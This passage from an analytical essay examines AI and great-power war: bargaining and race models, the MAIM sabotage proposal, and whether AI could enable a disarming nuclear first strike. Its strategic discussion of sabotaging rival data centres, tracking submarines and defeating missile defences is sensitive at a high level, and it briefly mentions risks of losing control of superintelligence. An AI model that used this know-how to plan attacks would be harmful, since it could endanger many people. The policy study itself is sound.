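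The argument also depends on how likely leaders think a decisive advantage is. One of Delaney's readers, who had studied the question for a while, objected that the chance was below 10 per cent, because even superintelligence would struggle to undermine a rival's second-strike capability. Another expected governments to see the technology mainly as a harmless commercial product, with military uses developing only gradually, as they did with computers.

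The disagreement between Delaney and his reader is large enough to change whether the declining state attacks. Suppose that next year the rising state either gains a complete advantage or stays evenly matched. If war costs each side 1, the declining state attacks when it puts the chance of a complete advantage above about 44 per cent. It would therefore attack if it accepted Delaney's estimate, but not if it accepted his reader's. If war costs each side 2, the threshold rises to about 68 per cent. The example shows that war could depend heavily on what a few leaders believe about a technology that nobody has seen. It doesn't give a probability of war, because both estimates are personal judgements and the costs are only illustrative.

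Fearon has since given a reason to think AI would shift the odds less than growth figures imply. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its economy is much smaller, and a government fighting for its survival would care a great deal. A country could then fall far behind in output while p2 rose only a little. This holds only if the country's leaders trust their nuclear weapons to survive a first strike.

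### Whether openness would help

Governments might attack because they misjudge each other's AI. Delaney thinks that showing each other more of their AI work would probably reduce the risk of an attack, but he isn't sure, because a government that learned more about a rival's progress might become more worried.

Powell's account of 1939 shows how that could happen. Throughout the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it made concessions in the hope that they would satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that he wanted more than they were prepared to concede, and this made them more willing to fight.

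Openness about AI could raise or lower the risk of war, depending on what it revealed. A government that wrongly believed its rival was months from superintelligence would be reassured by the evidence, while one that had dismissed a real and rapid advance would learn that its position was about to collapse. Openness can correct mistaken beliefs, but it gives the stronger side no new way to make a binding promise. Delaney therefore also wants to find ways for a country to commit not to misuse superintelligence, possibly with AI's help. He calls this the biggest single way to reduce the risk of war, but also very difficult.

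### When a preventive attack is most likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most systematic study of preventive attack over AGI. They take rapid progress towards AGI as given and ask how governments would respond. They set out the variables that create pressure for preventive war, consider how each applies to AGI, and examine three scenarios in which that pressure could lead to an attack. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Their conclusion is the same in the published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

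The bargaining model suggests one reason the country that is ahead might attack, although most discussion of the subject pictures the country that is behind as the attacker. A country with a monopoly on AGI is at its strongest before others catch up, so it is the declining state in the model. Suppose its rival's chance of winning a war would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 once the rival also had AGI. The left side of the condition is then 0.35, slightly more than the 0.31 for a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The country with the monopoly might also expect to lose less in a war, because it could use AGI to fight.

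This motive disappears if the leader expects to stay ahead anyway. Under hyperbolic growth, its advantage would widen every year, so it would lose nothing by waiting. If rivals could copy its systems within months, the leader would have much more reason to attack. So although fast copying makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, it could briefly make the leader more dangerous.

The newsletter Import AI drew a different lesson from the RAND study. Its answer to whether the race makes war more likely was "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This creates a dilemma for AI specialists, because officials can't prepare for a technology they know little about, but may see more reason to attack if specialists convince them of its power. Import AI acknowledged this but noted that most people would still choose to inform officials.

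### Whether speed is the danger or the remedy

Kreps wants fast, visible progress towards AGI, whereas Brundage fears the speed. Kreps's argument starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. If rivals can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, they assume the worst and respond in kind. She points to the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits. AI could be worse in this respect because software progress, unlike missiles, usually can't be counted.

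Her remedy needs only moderate openness. Governments could see test results, the scale of training runs and how much computing power a rival was using, but not the models themselves. She also thinks AGI could help leaders understand each other. For example, a government might use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or whether sanctions would lead to escalation. Rivals could run separate systems that followed shared rules for testing and for describing results.

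This addresses wars caused by private information, but Fearon's bluffing problem also applies to the simulations. A state that gains by appearing tougher than it is would have a reason to supply misleading information about itself. Kreps admits that one state might exploit another's openness, and that China in particular might see an advantage in secrecy. She hopes for small, verifiable steps, since even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

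Brundage doubts that governments would have time for such steps. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, military contacts and thinking about deterrence, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to attack on incomplete information. In the bargaining model, too, a sudden shift in power leaves less room for a deal than a gradual one.

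But the dispute tends to conflate how fast AI advances with how fast the balance of power shifts, which are separate in the model. If both countries advanced very quickly and stayed level, p2 would equal p1 and the declining state's reason to attack would disappear. Fast progress causes a commitment problem only when one side gains much more from it than the other. Kreps's case for speed is therefore most convincing when the race is close and visible, and least convincing when a few months' lead in AI research could grow into a lead of years.

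Brundage's other objection concerns accidents and unsafe systems, which the model does not cover. He noted that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if their competitors did. Outside experts also had less time to test new models, a few days or weeks compared with several months in some earlier cases. Two countries racing side by side might have no reason to attack each other but still push each other into releasing AI that neither could control.

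## Models of racing, restraint and threatened sabotage

A country that slows down to make its AI safe may lose the race to one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off as a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

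A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, s. Overtaking is then worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise its safety level only to Δ/e before the runner-up has a reason to overtake. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

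The table uses the model's formulas with µ = 2, so gaps in capability can be up to twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In each row the risk is lowest when the teams know no one's capabilities, not even their own. A team without this information must weigh a small gain in its odds of winning against a definite loss of safety. A leader that can see a rival just behind it knows that it would lose the race if it stayed careful. But more knowledge sometimes lowers the risk. If capability matters little and enmity is low (µ and e both 0.5), two teams that know each other's capabilities run a 67 per cent risk, compared with 78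 per cent if each knows only its own.

In a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, information can again raise or lower the risk, depending on whether rivals learn that they are far apart or close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

This is a problem for Kreps's proposal that governments let each other see test results and the scale of training runs. Such openness might prevent a war that starts from a misjudgement, but in a close race it would also show both sides how close they were. Nobody knows µ for real AI development, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down and that the teams can't negotiate.

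### The prisoner's dilemma of the AGI race

Governments can negotiate a slowdown, but the deal may not last. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet when both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the AGI race has this structure.

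Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other gets AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war. The table gives one country's expected payoff, with illustrative values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2.

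| Choices | Payoff to this country | If c = 10 | If c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 44 |
| Only the rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 20 |

When c is 10, accelerating gives a country a higher payoff whether its rival holds back (74 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 26). Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by holding back. When c is 40, the countries are in what game theorists call a coordination game, where each does best by copying its rival. Mutual restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, but so is mutual racing.

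The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left side, 24 in this example, is a country's expected gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting the shared loss c. A larger shared risk or a smaller first-mover gain makes restraint stable. If A were 50 instead of 100, the left side would be 9, which is below even the lower value of c. Restraint would also be stable if neglecting safety saved so little time that x were 0.4, because the left side would then be 8.

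Checking on the rival matters in the coordination game, where each country holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same. With c at 40, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to do so (24 divided by 40). Checking doesn't help in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, since a country would accelerate even if it were certain that its rival would not.

Checking on each other also matters if the countries can revise their choices. Abraham and colleagues extend the game to many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Both countries could then hold back until one catches the other accelerating, after which both would accelerate permanently.

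This example uses the version with c at 10 and assumes that both countries earn the same before AGI arrives, whatever they choose. A country that cheats gains 24 if AGI arrives before its rival notices. It bears the shared cost of 10 in either case, because at least one country will be accelerating when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 25 per cent a year and the rival takes a year to notice, the expected gain is 6, which is less than the cost, so neither country has reason to cheat. If the rival takes two years, the chance that AGI arrives first is 44 per cent, the expected gain is 10.5, and restraint breaks down.

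Even if violations are detected within a year, restraint fails once the annual chance of AGI passes about 42 per cent. An agreement to hold back is therefore most likely to fail when AGI seems closest. Governments that expect the agreement to collapse later also have less reason to keep it now.

The game assumes that both countries face the same payoffs and agree about the risks. If one government puts the shared cost at 10, it will accelerate whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts the cost at 40 will then accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues also note that a follower might gain more than the leader by learning from the leader's work, which would remove the reason to race.

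*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In a single round, both choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Repetition can support restraint in the game of Abraham and colleagues but not in Root's, so the prospect of dealing with a rival again is not enough by itself to produce cooperation.

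In Root's model, cooperation becomes possible when risks such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI build up over time. The RAND payoff table suggests why, since the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game if c rose year by year from 10 to more than 24. But by then the two countries would already have faced years of risk, and both governments would have to notice that the danger had grown.

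### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might also offer a laggard technology in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up its pursuit of transformative AI and the leader shares its lesser discoveries. Each time the leader discovers something new, it passes on something older, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one country is experimenting.

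Cash often works less well than shared technology. If the leader paid the laggard to stop research altogether, the gap would widen until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

Whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is. If the lesser discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out of the race anyway. If they are worth more and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the lead must be neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader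 sees too little threat to keep sharing.

In the model, a larger penalty for losing the race can make the pact easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut that penalty from 4 to 1 in this example, no gap made the pact work, because the leader had less to fear from a race and preferred not to share. The pact can sometimes survive even when secret research cannot be detected, for instance if accidents are harmful enough to deter the laggard from experimenting.

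However, the laggard must agree to concede the race. In the model, losing reduces its payoff by a fixed amount in each period, and it can't attack. If losing meant living at the leader's mercy, a great power would probably agree only once it had almost no chance of winning. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which inspired the model, offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. But it let the five existing nuclear powers keep theirs, so it isn't evidence that one great power would accept such a bargain from its main rival.

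### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

People who want the United States to race usually argue that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument. They also assume that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and care most about their own survival. They conclude that a race would be self-defeating.

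On these assumptions, a government that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have reason to attack that rival's data centres and chip factories, in the hope of keeping the war limited. The leading country could escape this danger only if its rivals didn't understand the technology, if it could hide its progress, or if its rivals thought they might win. Rivals that didn't understand the technology wouldn't be racing, and a project that needed so many chips and so much electricity would be hard to hide. Rivals that still hoped to win would have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time for safety.

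Spying creates a similar dilemma, because rivals who steal the technology can keep up, but those who fail to steal it have more reason to attack.

A country that won the race would then have to control a system capable of defeating any army, including its own. Katzke and Futerman think that only very rapid progress could produce such a large lead, and that this would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if the winner were a democracy and its control methods worked, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the country's other institutions and end democratic rule.

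They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the RAND coordination game. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint gives each state 10 and mutual racing gives each 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do so, and even weak checks on compliance would be enough to support restraint.

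The threshold is that low because Katzke and Futerman rate mutual restraint at five times the value of winning. This rating depends on their assumptions that states want security rather than dominance and that racing is very dangerous. But they take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government that expected to win, trusted its engineers and doubted that its rival would attack might prefer victory to restraint, and the race would then be a prisoner's dilemma again.

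One of their own examples shows how much the probabilities matter. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it first. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of China building first to below 10 per cent. Some rulers also might not see the concentration of power as a danger, because they expect to hold that power themselves.

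The argument fails if superintelligence brings no decisive military advantage, but so does the main case for racing. Countries could still reach superintelligence through ordinary commercial competition. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. But if companies reached superintelligence by gradually improving the models they already sold, there might be no separate project to find. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

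### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a great power would sabotage any rival that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Alongside MAIM, they also recommend keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and investing in domestic AI.

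The sabotage could escalate in steps. A government would use espionage to learn which projects to worry about. It could then spoil a rival's training runs through covert operations, disable its data centres with cyberattacks, and finally destroy them with physical attacks. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article in favour of MAIM, suggests that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Beijing or Moscow might make the same threat against an American project.

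In the RAND game, a threat of sabotage would reduce the gain from accelerating alone, which was 24 when the cost, c, was 10. If sabotage restored an even contest half the time, the gain would fall to 12, still more than the cost. Sabotage would have to succeed at least 58 per cent of the time to deter acceleration.

MAIM can therefore be an equilibrium only if governments can see when a rival crosses a red line and sabotage usually works. Retaliation must also be limited enough that a government would carry out its threat. Finally, a country that holds back must be safe from attack, or it gains nothing by holding back. Without that assurance, MAIM would resemble the mutual sabotage in Root's first game.

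The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt most of these conditions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises their argument that the threat isn't believable because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Under the proposal, however, sabotage need not involve bombing. Covert operations and cyberattacks would be less likely to cause a wider war, but they might delay a project for only a few weeks, and engineers could repair the weakness the attackers had used.

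The RAND critics also see no obvious point at which to attack, and they doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. In their TIME article, proponents of MAIM expect rivals to act when a state approaches superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. But that point may not be clear, because AI already does part of AI research, and its share could grow month by month without any change visible by satellite.

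Another objection is that a country might reach superintelligence before anyone attacked, and then use it to block the attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate this, arguing that states would not wait for a rival to turn superintelligence into a weapon. Earlier sabotage is more likely to work, but also more likely to target an ordinary project by mistake. This trade-off seems to be MAIM's most serious weakness, and better sabotage tools would not remove it.

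The critics worry most that MAIM would make war more likely, because each side would watch the other's AI with near-paranoia and be ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will resort to sabotage anyway, since no superpower would accept a large disadvantage in AI. If they are right, agreed rules for sabotage might be safer than improvised attacks. Mazarr sees little evidence for their view so far. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching.

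Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War comparison backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. Under MAIM, each side would have to remain able to destroy the other's AI projects, but each would have a strong incentive to take that ability away from the other.

A country could protect its AI projects from sabotage by hiding them or spreading them over many sites. According to Katzke and Futerman, protecting a project from spies probably means concentrating it in one place, where a single attack could destroy it. Spreading it out would make it harder to destroy but would give spies more ways in. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work best against a few huge data centres, and less well if developers learned to train advanced AI on scattered or much smaller clusters.

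### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but admits that they trust each other too little for such promises to be enough. He would back them up with better intelligence about rival projects, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks. This includes dispersed and hardened data centres, but also much stronger cybersecurity and disaster preparation, because he expects the main dangers to be a series of separate harms from misuse and loss of control. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition, whatever its pace, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

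Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. No single advance would then give one side complete dominance, and governments would have time to adapt. If AI research accelerated as sharply as some growth models allow, the commitment problem would be at its most severe, undermining promises not to attack. Resilience would still help a country withstand sabotage and a rival's new weapons.

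Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues sets out three ways to avert attacks on AI projects.

- Denial makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. A government can harden its data centres, conceal them, or make sure that work can resume quickly after an attack.
- Punishment makes an attack look too costly, through the threat of retaliation.
- Reassurance makes peace look better than an attack. A government can open its work to a rival or offer to share technology, as in Stafford and Trager's pact.

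Deterrence by punishment is hardest to apply to the most likely kinds of attack. A missile strike on a data centre would be easy to attribute, but a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or the assassination of a researcher might never be traced. A threat of massive retaliation for a minor or deniable attack is also hard to believe. Deterrence by denial, which means making attacks likely to fail, works even when nobody can identify the attacker.

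Denial can make it harder to reassure a rival, though. A hidden data centre is harder to attack, but a rival that discovers it may conclude that it has found the secret bid for dominance it feared. Hardened buildings, spare equipment and backup copies protect a project without hiding it, so a government could invest in them and still let its rival see roughly how far its AI had advanced.

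## Technical assessments: could AI give one side a decisive military victory?

The models of bargaining and racing take the military value of a lead in AI as given. Whether AI could deliver outright victory depends first on nuclear weapons, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities after an attack can refuse the demands of a much stronger rival. To win, the country leading in AI would have to find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, stop launch orders from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles that remained. Strategists call an attack that destroys a whole nuclear arsenal at once a "splendid first strike".

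### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explain why. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, but nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and shipping makes the background noisier every year.

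AI might find submarines by combining clues too faint to use separately. These include sounds, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and the slight surface wake that satellite radar can sometimes detect. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests also using satellites that send laser pulses into the sea. He says these could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres, within normal operating depths, but only in clear weather. Because the satellites would sight submarines only occasionally, he thinks an attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each one. Winter-Levy replies that most such drones have little endurance and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number.

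The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where their own sensors can help protect them. Fearon relays a more drastic suggestion that the nuclear powers could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans.

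Defenders don't always adapt quickly, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. But it never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick predicts that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years, but the accuracy of that forecast depends on its assumptions about how fast sensors improve.

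### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews hide the trucks in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and move them in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. AI could search this material quickly, and developers could train it partly on pictures of the launchers that China parades through Beijing.

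In most unclassified studies, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where each truck might be, so it does not need to know the truck's exact location. If a truck can drive in any direction at 30 kilometres an hour, ten minutes after a sighting it could be anywhere within about 79 square kilometres. If AI cut the delay to five minutes, that area would shrink to about 20 square kilometres, but doubling the truck's speed would restore the original area.

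As this example suggests, the defender's best replies can be simple, such as driving faster, hanging netting over roads and building decoy trucks. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites, although its rival might take that as the start of a war. Winter-Levy stresses that a country doesn't need AI as good as its rival's to do most of these things.

### Disabling command and control

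An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American network that warns of attacks and sends launch orders has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts, but finding the deepest bunkers would not be enough to destroy them, because some are about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

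Cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and the hardest to assess. AI can already find unknown flaws in software. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over an early-warning system but might confuse it or delay a response. Fearon points out that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored contact. The attacker would probably also need to stay hidden inside the network for a long time, and a defender who found the intruder might conclude that a nuclear attack was imminent.

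Governments can disconnect these networks from the internet and use printed tables of random codes. They can also arrange for retaliation without a final order. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if it detected that the leadership was gone. Such arrangements make an attack on the leadership less useful but a false alarm more dangerous.

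### Missile defence

Long-range missiles travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and can fly between the United States and Russia or China in roughly 30 minutes. In that time, a defence system has to detect the launch, predict each missile's path and hit it. AI could predict the paths faster, help tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors.

Decoys are the main difficulty for missile defence. Above the atmosphere, no air slows a light balloon, so it can travel alongside a heavy warhead. It also costs far less than the interceptor sent to destroy it. AI can learn to recognise decoys only from data about them, which rivals can hide or falsify by altering their missile tests. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

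An enemy can also evade missile defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles underwater. Even a perfect missile defence would therefore leave coastal cities exposed to torpedo attack.

### The odds of destroying everything

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attack has a 0.99 probability of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. On average, one launcher survives. The table gives the chance of complete success for arsenals of different sizes.

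| Launchers | 90% chance of destroying each | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 5% | 74% |

To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker would need the chance of missing each one to be no more than about 1 in 10,000. Missing a submarine would be especially serious, because one can carry as many as 200 warheads. If missile defences had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of those 200, two would still get through on average.

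The calculation assumes that each failure is independent, but one mistake could affect many launchers. Suppose the attacker's tracking has a 90 per cent chance of working perfectly and a 10 per cent chance of being fooled by a new kind of decoy, which would let a tenth of the 100 launchers escape. Each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, and one still survives on average, but the chance of destroying them all is now 90 per cent. In the most extreme case, a single fault would ruin the whole attack, which would then succeed completely 99 per cent of the time and otherwise leave all 100 launchers ready to fire.

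An attacker who knew only the figure of 0.99 could therefore not tell whether its chance of complete success was 37 per cent or 99 per cent. Peacetime tracking could show how often the attacker lost sight of one truck or submarine, but it would reveal much less about how many the attacker would lose sight of at once in a war, when the defender used decoys and jamming that it had kept secret.

As Fearon stresses, the attacker also couldn't rehearse the strike. It couldn't safely test malware on a rival's launch network either, because the test might look like the first step of an attack. It would have to test the malware on a copy, built from what it knew about one of the rival's most secret systems.

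### The case that mutual vulnerability will last

Fearon doubts that any lead in AI could end the threat of nuclear retaliation. He allows that AI could make a first strike more effective against today's forces, but thinks an attacker would have to overcome all of the defender's countermeasures at once. He also argues that even a superintelligence could not predict some things, such as a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in a private room. A navy could similarly choose its patrol routes at random, so that a rival would have to detect its submarines rather than predict their routes. Fearon cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. Winter-Levy is less sure, since problems that are impossible to solve exactly often have good approximate solutions, though an approximation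 is of little use to an attacker that has to find every submarine.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect nuclear deterrence to survive, but they put more weight on timing. If AI improves an attacker's weapons faster than the defender can adapt, there could be periods when the defender is vulnerable. Even a very rapid advance in AI would not remove every delay, since the attacker's armed forces would still have to test new systems, change their plans and persuade political leaders to take an enormous risk. However, the defender's bureaucracy could be just as slow, and it might not know that it needed to hurry.

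Strategists also disagree about how complete a first strike has to be. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI is much more likely to make a partly successful strike possible than a perfect one, so its importance depends partly on how much damage a government would accept. That is a political judgement, which leaders might make differently in a desperate crisis than in peacetime.

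### The case that a large lead could end it

Carl Shulman disagrees mainly because of industrial scale. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he supposes that AI and robots have multiplied a country's output many times. The country could then build thousands or even tens of thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and send tiny drones across the border to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. He thinks a rival one or two years behind in technology might have no chance. The leading country might disarm the rival with few casualties on either side, which would weaken the moral objections to attacking.

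That many interceptors would make up for many independent failures. If each has an even chance of hitting, ten will stop a warhead 99.9 per cent of the time. Ten for each of the 200 warheads from one submarine would stop all of them about 82 per cent of the time, and 20 for each would do so 99.98 per cent of the time. But if the same decoy fools every interceptor, sending more achieves nothing. A very large industry could build several kinds of interceptor that fail for different reasons, though its designers would still have to guess what the enemy had hidden.

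Pimpale reaches a conclusion similar to Shulman's without assuming advances in robotics. He starts from the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to counter each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses because it must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would win. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, mainly by doing the work of engineers and administrators.

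A tenfold saving would be difficult, judging by Pimpale's own figures. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenfold saving, the remaining costs, mostly production and materials, would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that components could become much cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

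Even a tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor in his example down to the price of the missile, and decoys would still be cheaper. Reaching his $100,000 interceptor would take a hundredfold saving. His argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, an assumption that would fail if the rival soon acquired similar AI.

Two other developments he describes could make a state more willing to attack. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with smaller explosions, and he thinks a first strike could then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. Submarines could also fire missiles on low trajectories that cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, leaving the defender less time to launch its own missiles before they were hit.

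The argument that AI could make a disarming strike possible is strongest for small or poorly protected arsenals. As the table shows, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has a 90 per cent chance of eliminating an arsenal of ten. A country that keeps only one missile submarine at sea depends entirely on that submarine staying hidden. Missile defence also works much better against a few missiles than against hundreds. Fearon's conclusion covers only states that have taken care to protect their forces, so AI might leave the largest nuclear powers able to deter each other while smaller ones lose their deterrent.

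Warnings that mutual vulnerability is ending are older than today's AI. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars made this claim in 2006 and repeated it in 2023. No government has tested it by attempting a disarming strike. That could be because such a strike was impossible, or only because no leader thought it worth the risk.

### Conventional war

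An economy far larger than its rival's could bring an easy victory in a war without nuclear weapons. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the classic explanation in 1916. He assumed that every unit on each side can fire at any unit on the other, so each side loses units at a rate proportional to the size of the enemy force:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Here A and B are the numbers of units on the two sides, and a and b measure how effective each side's units are. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives Lanchester's square law, under which aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle.

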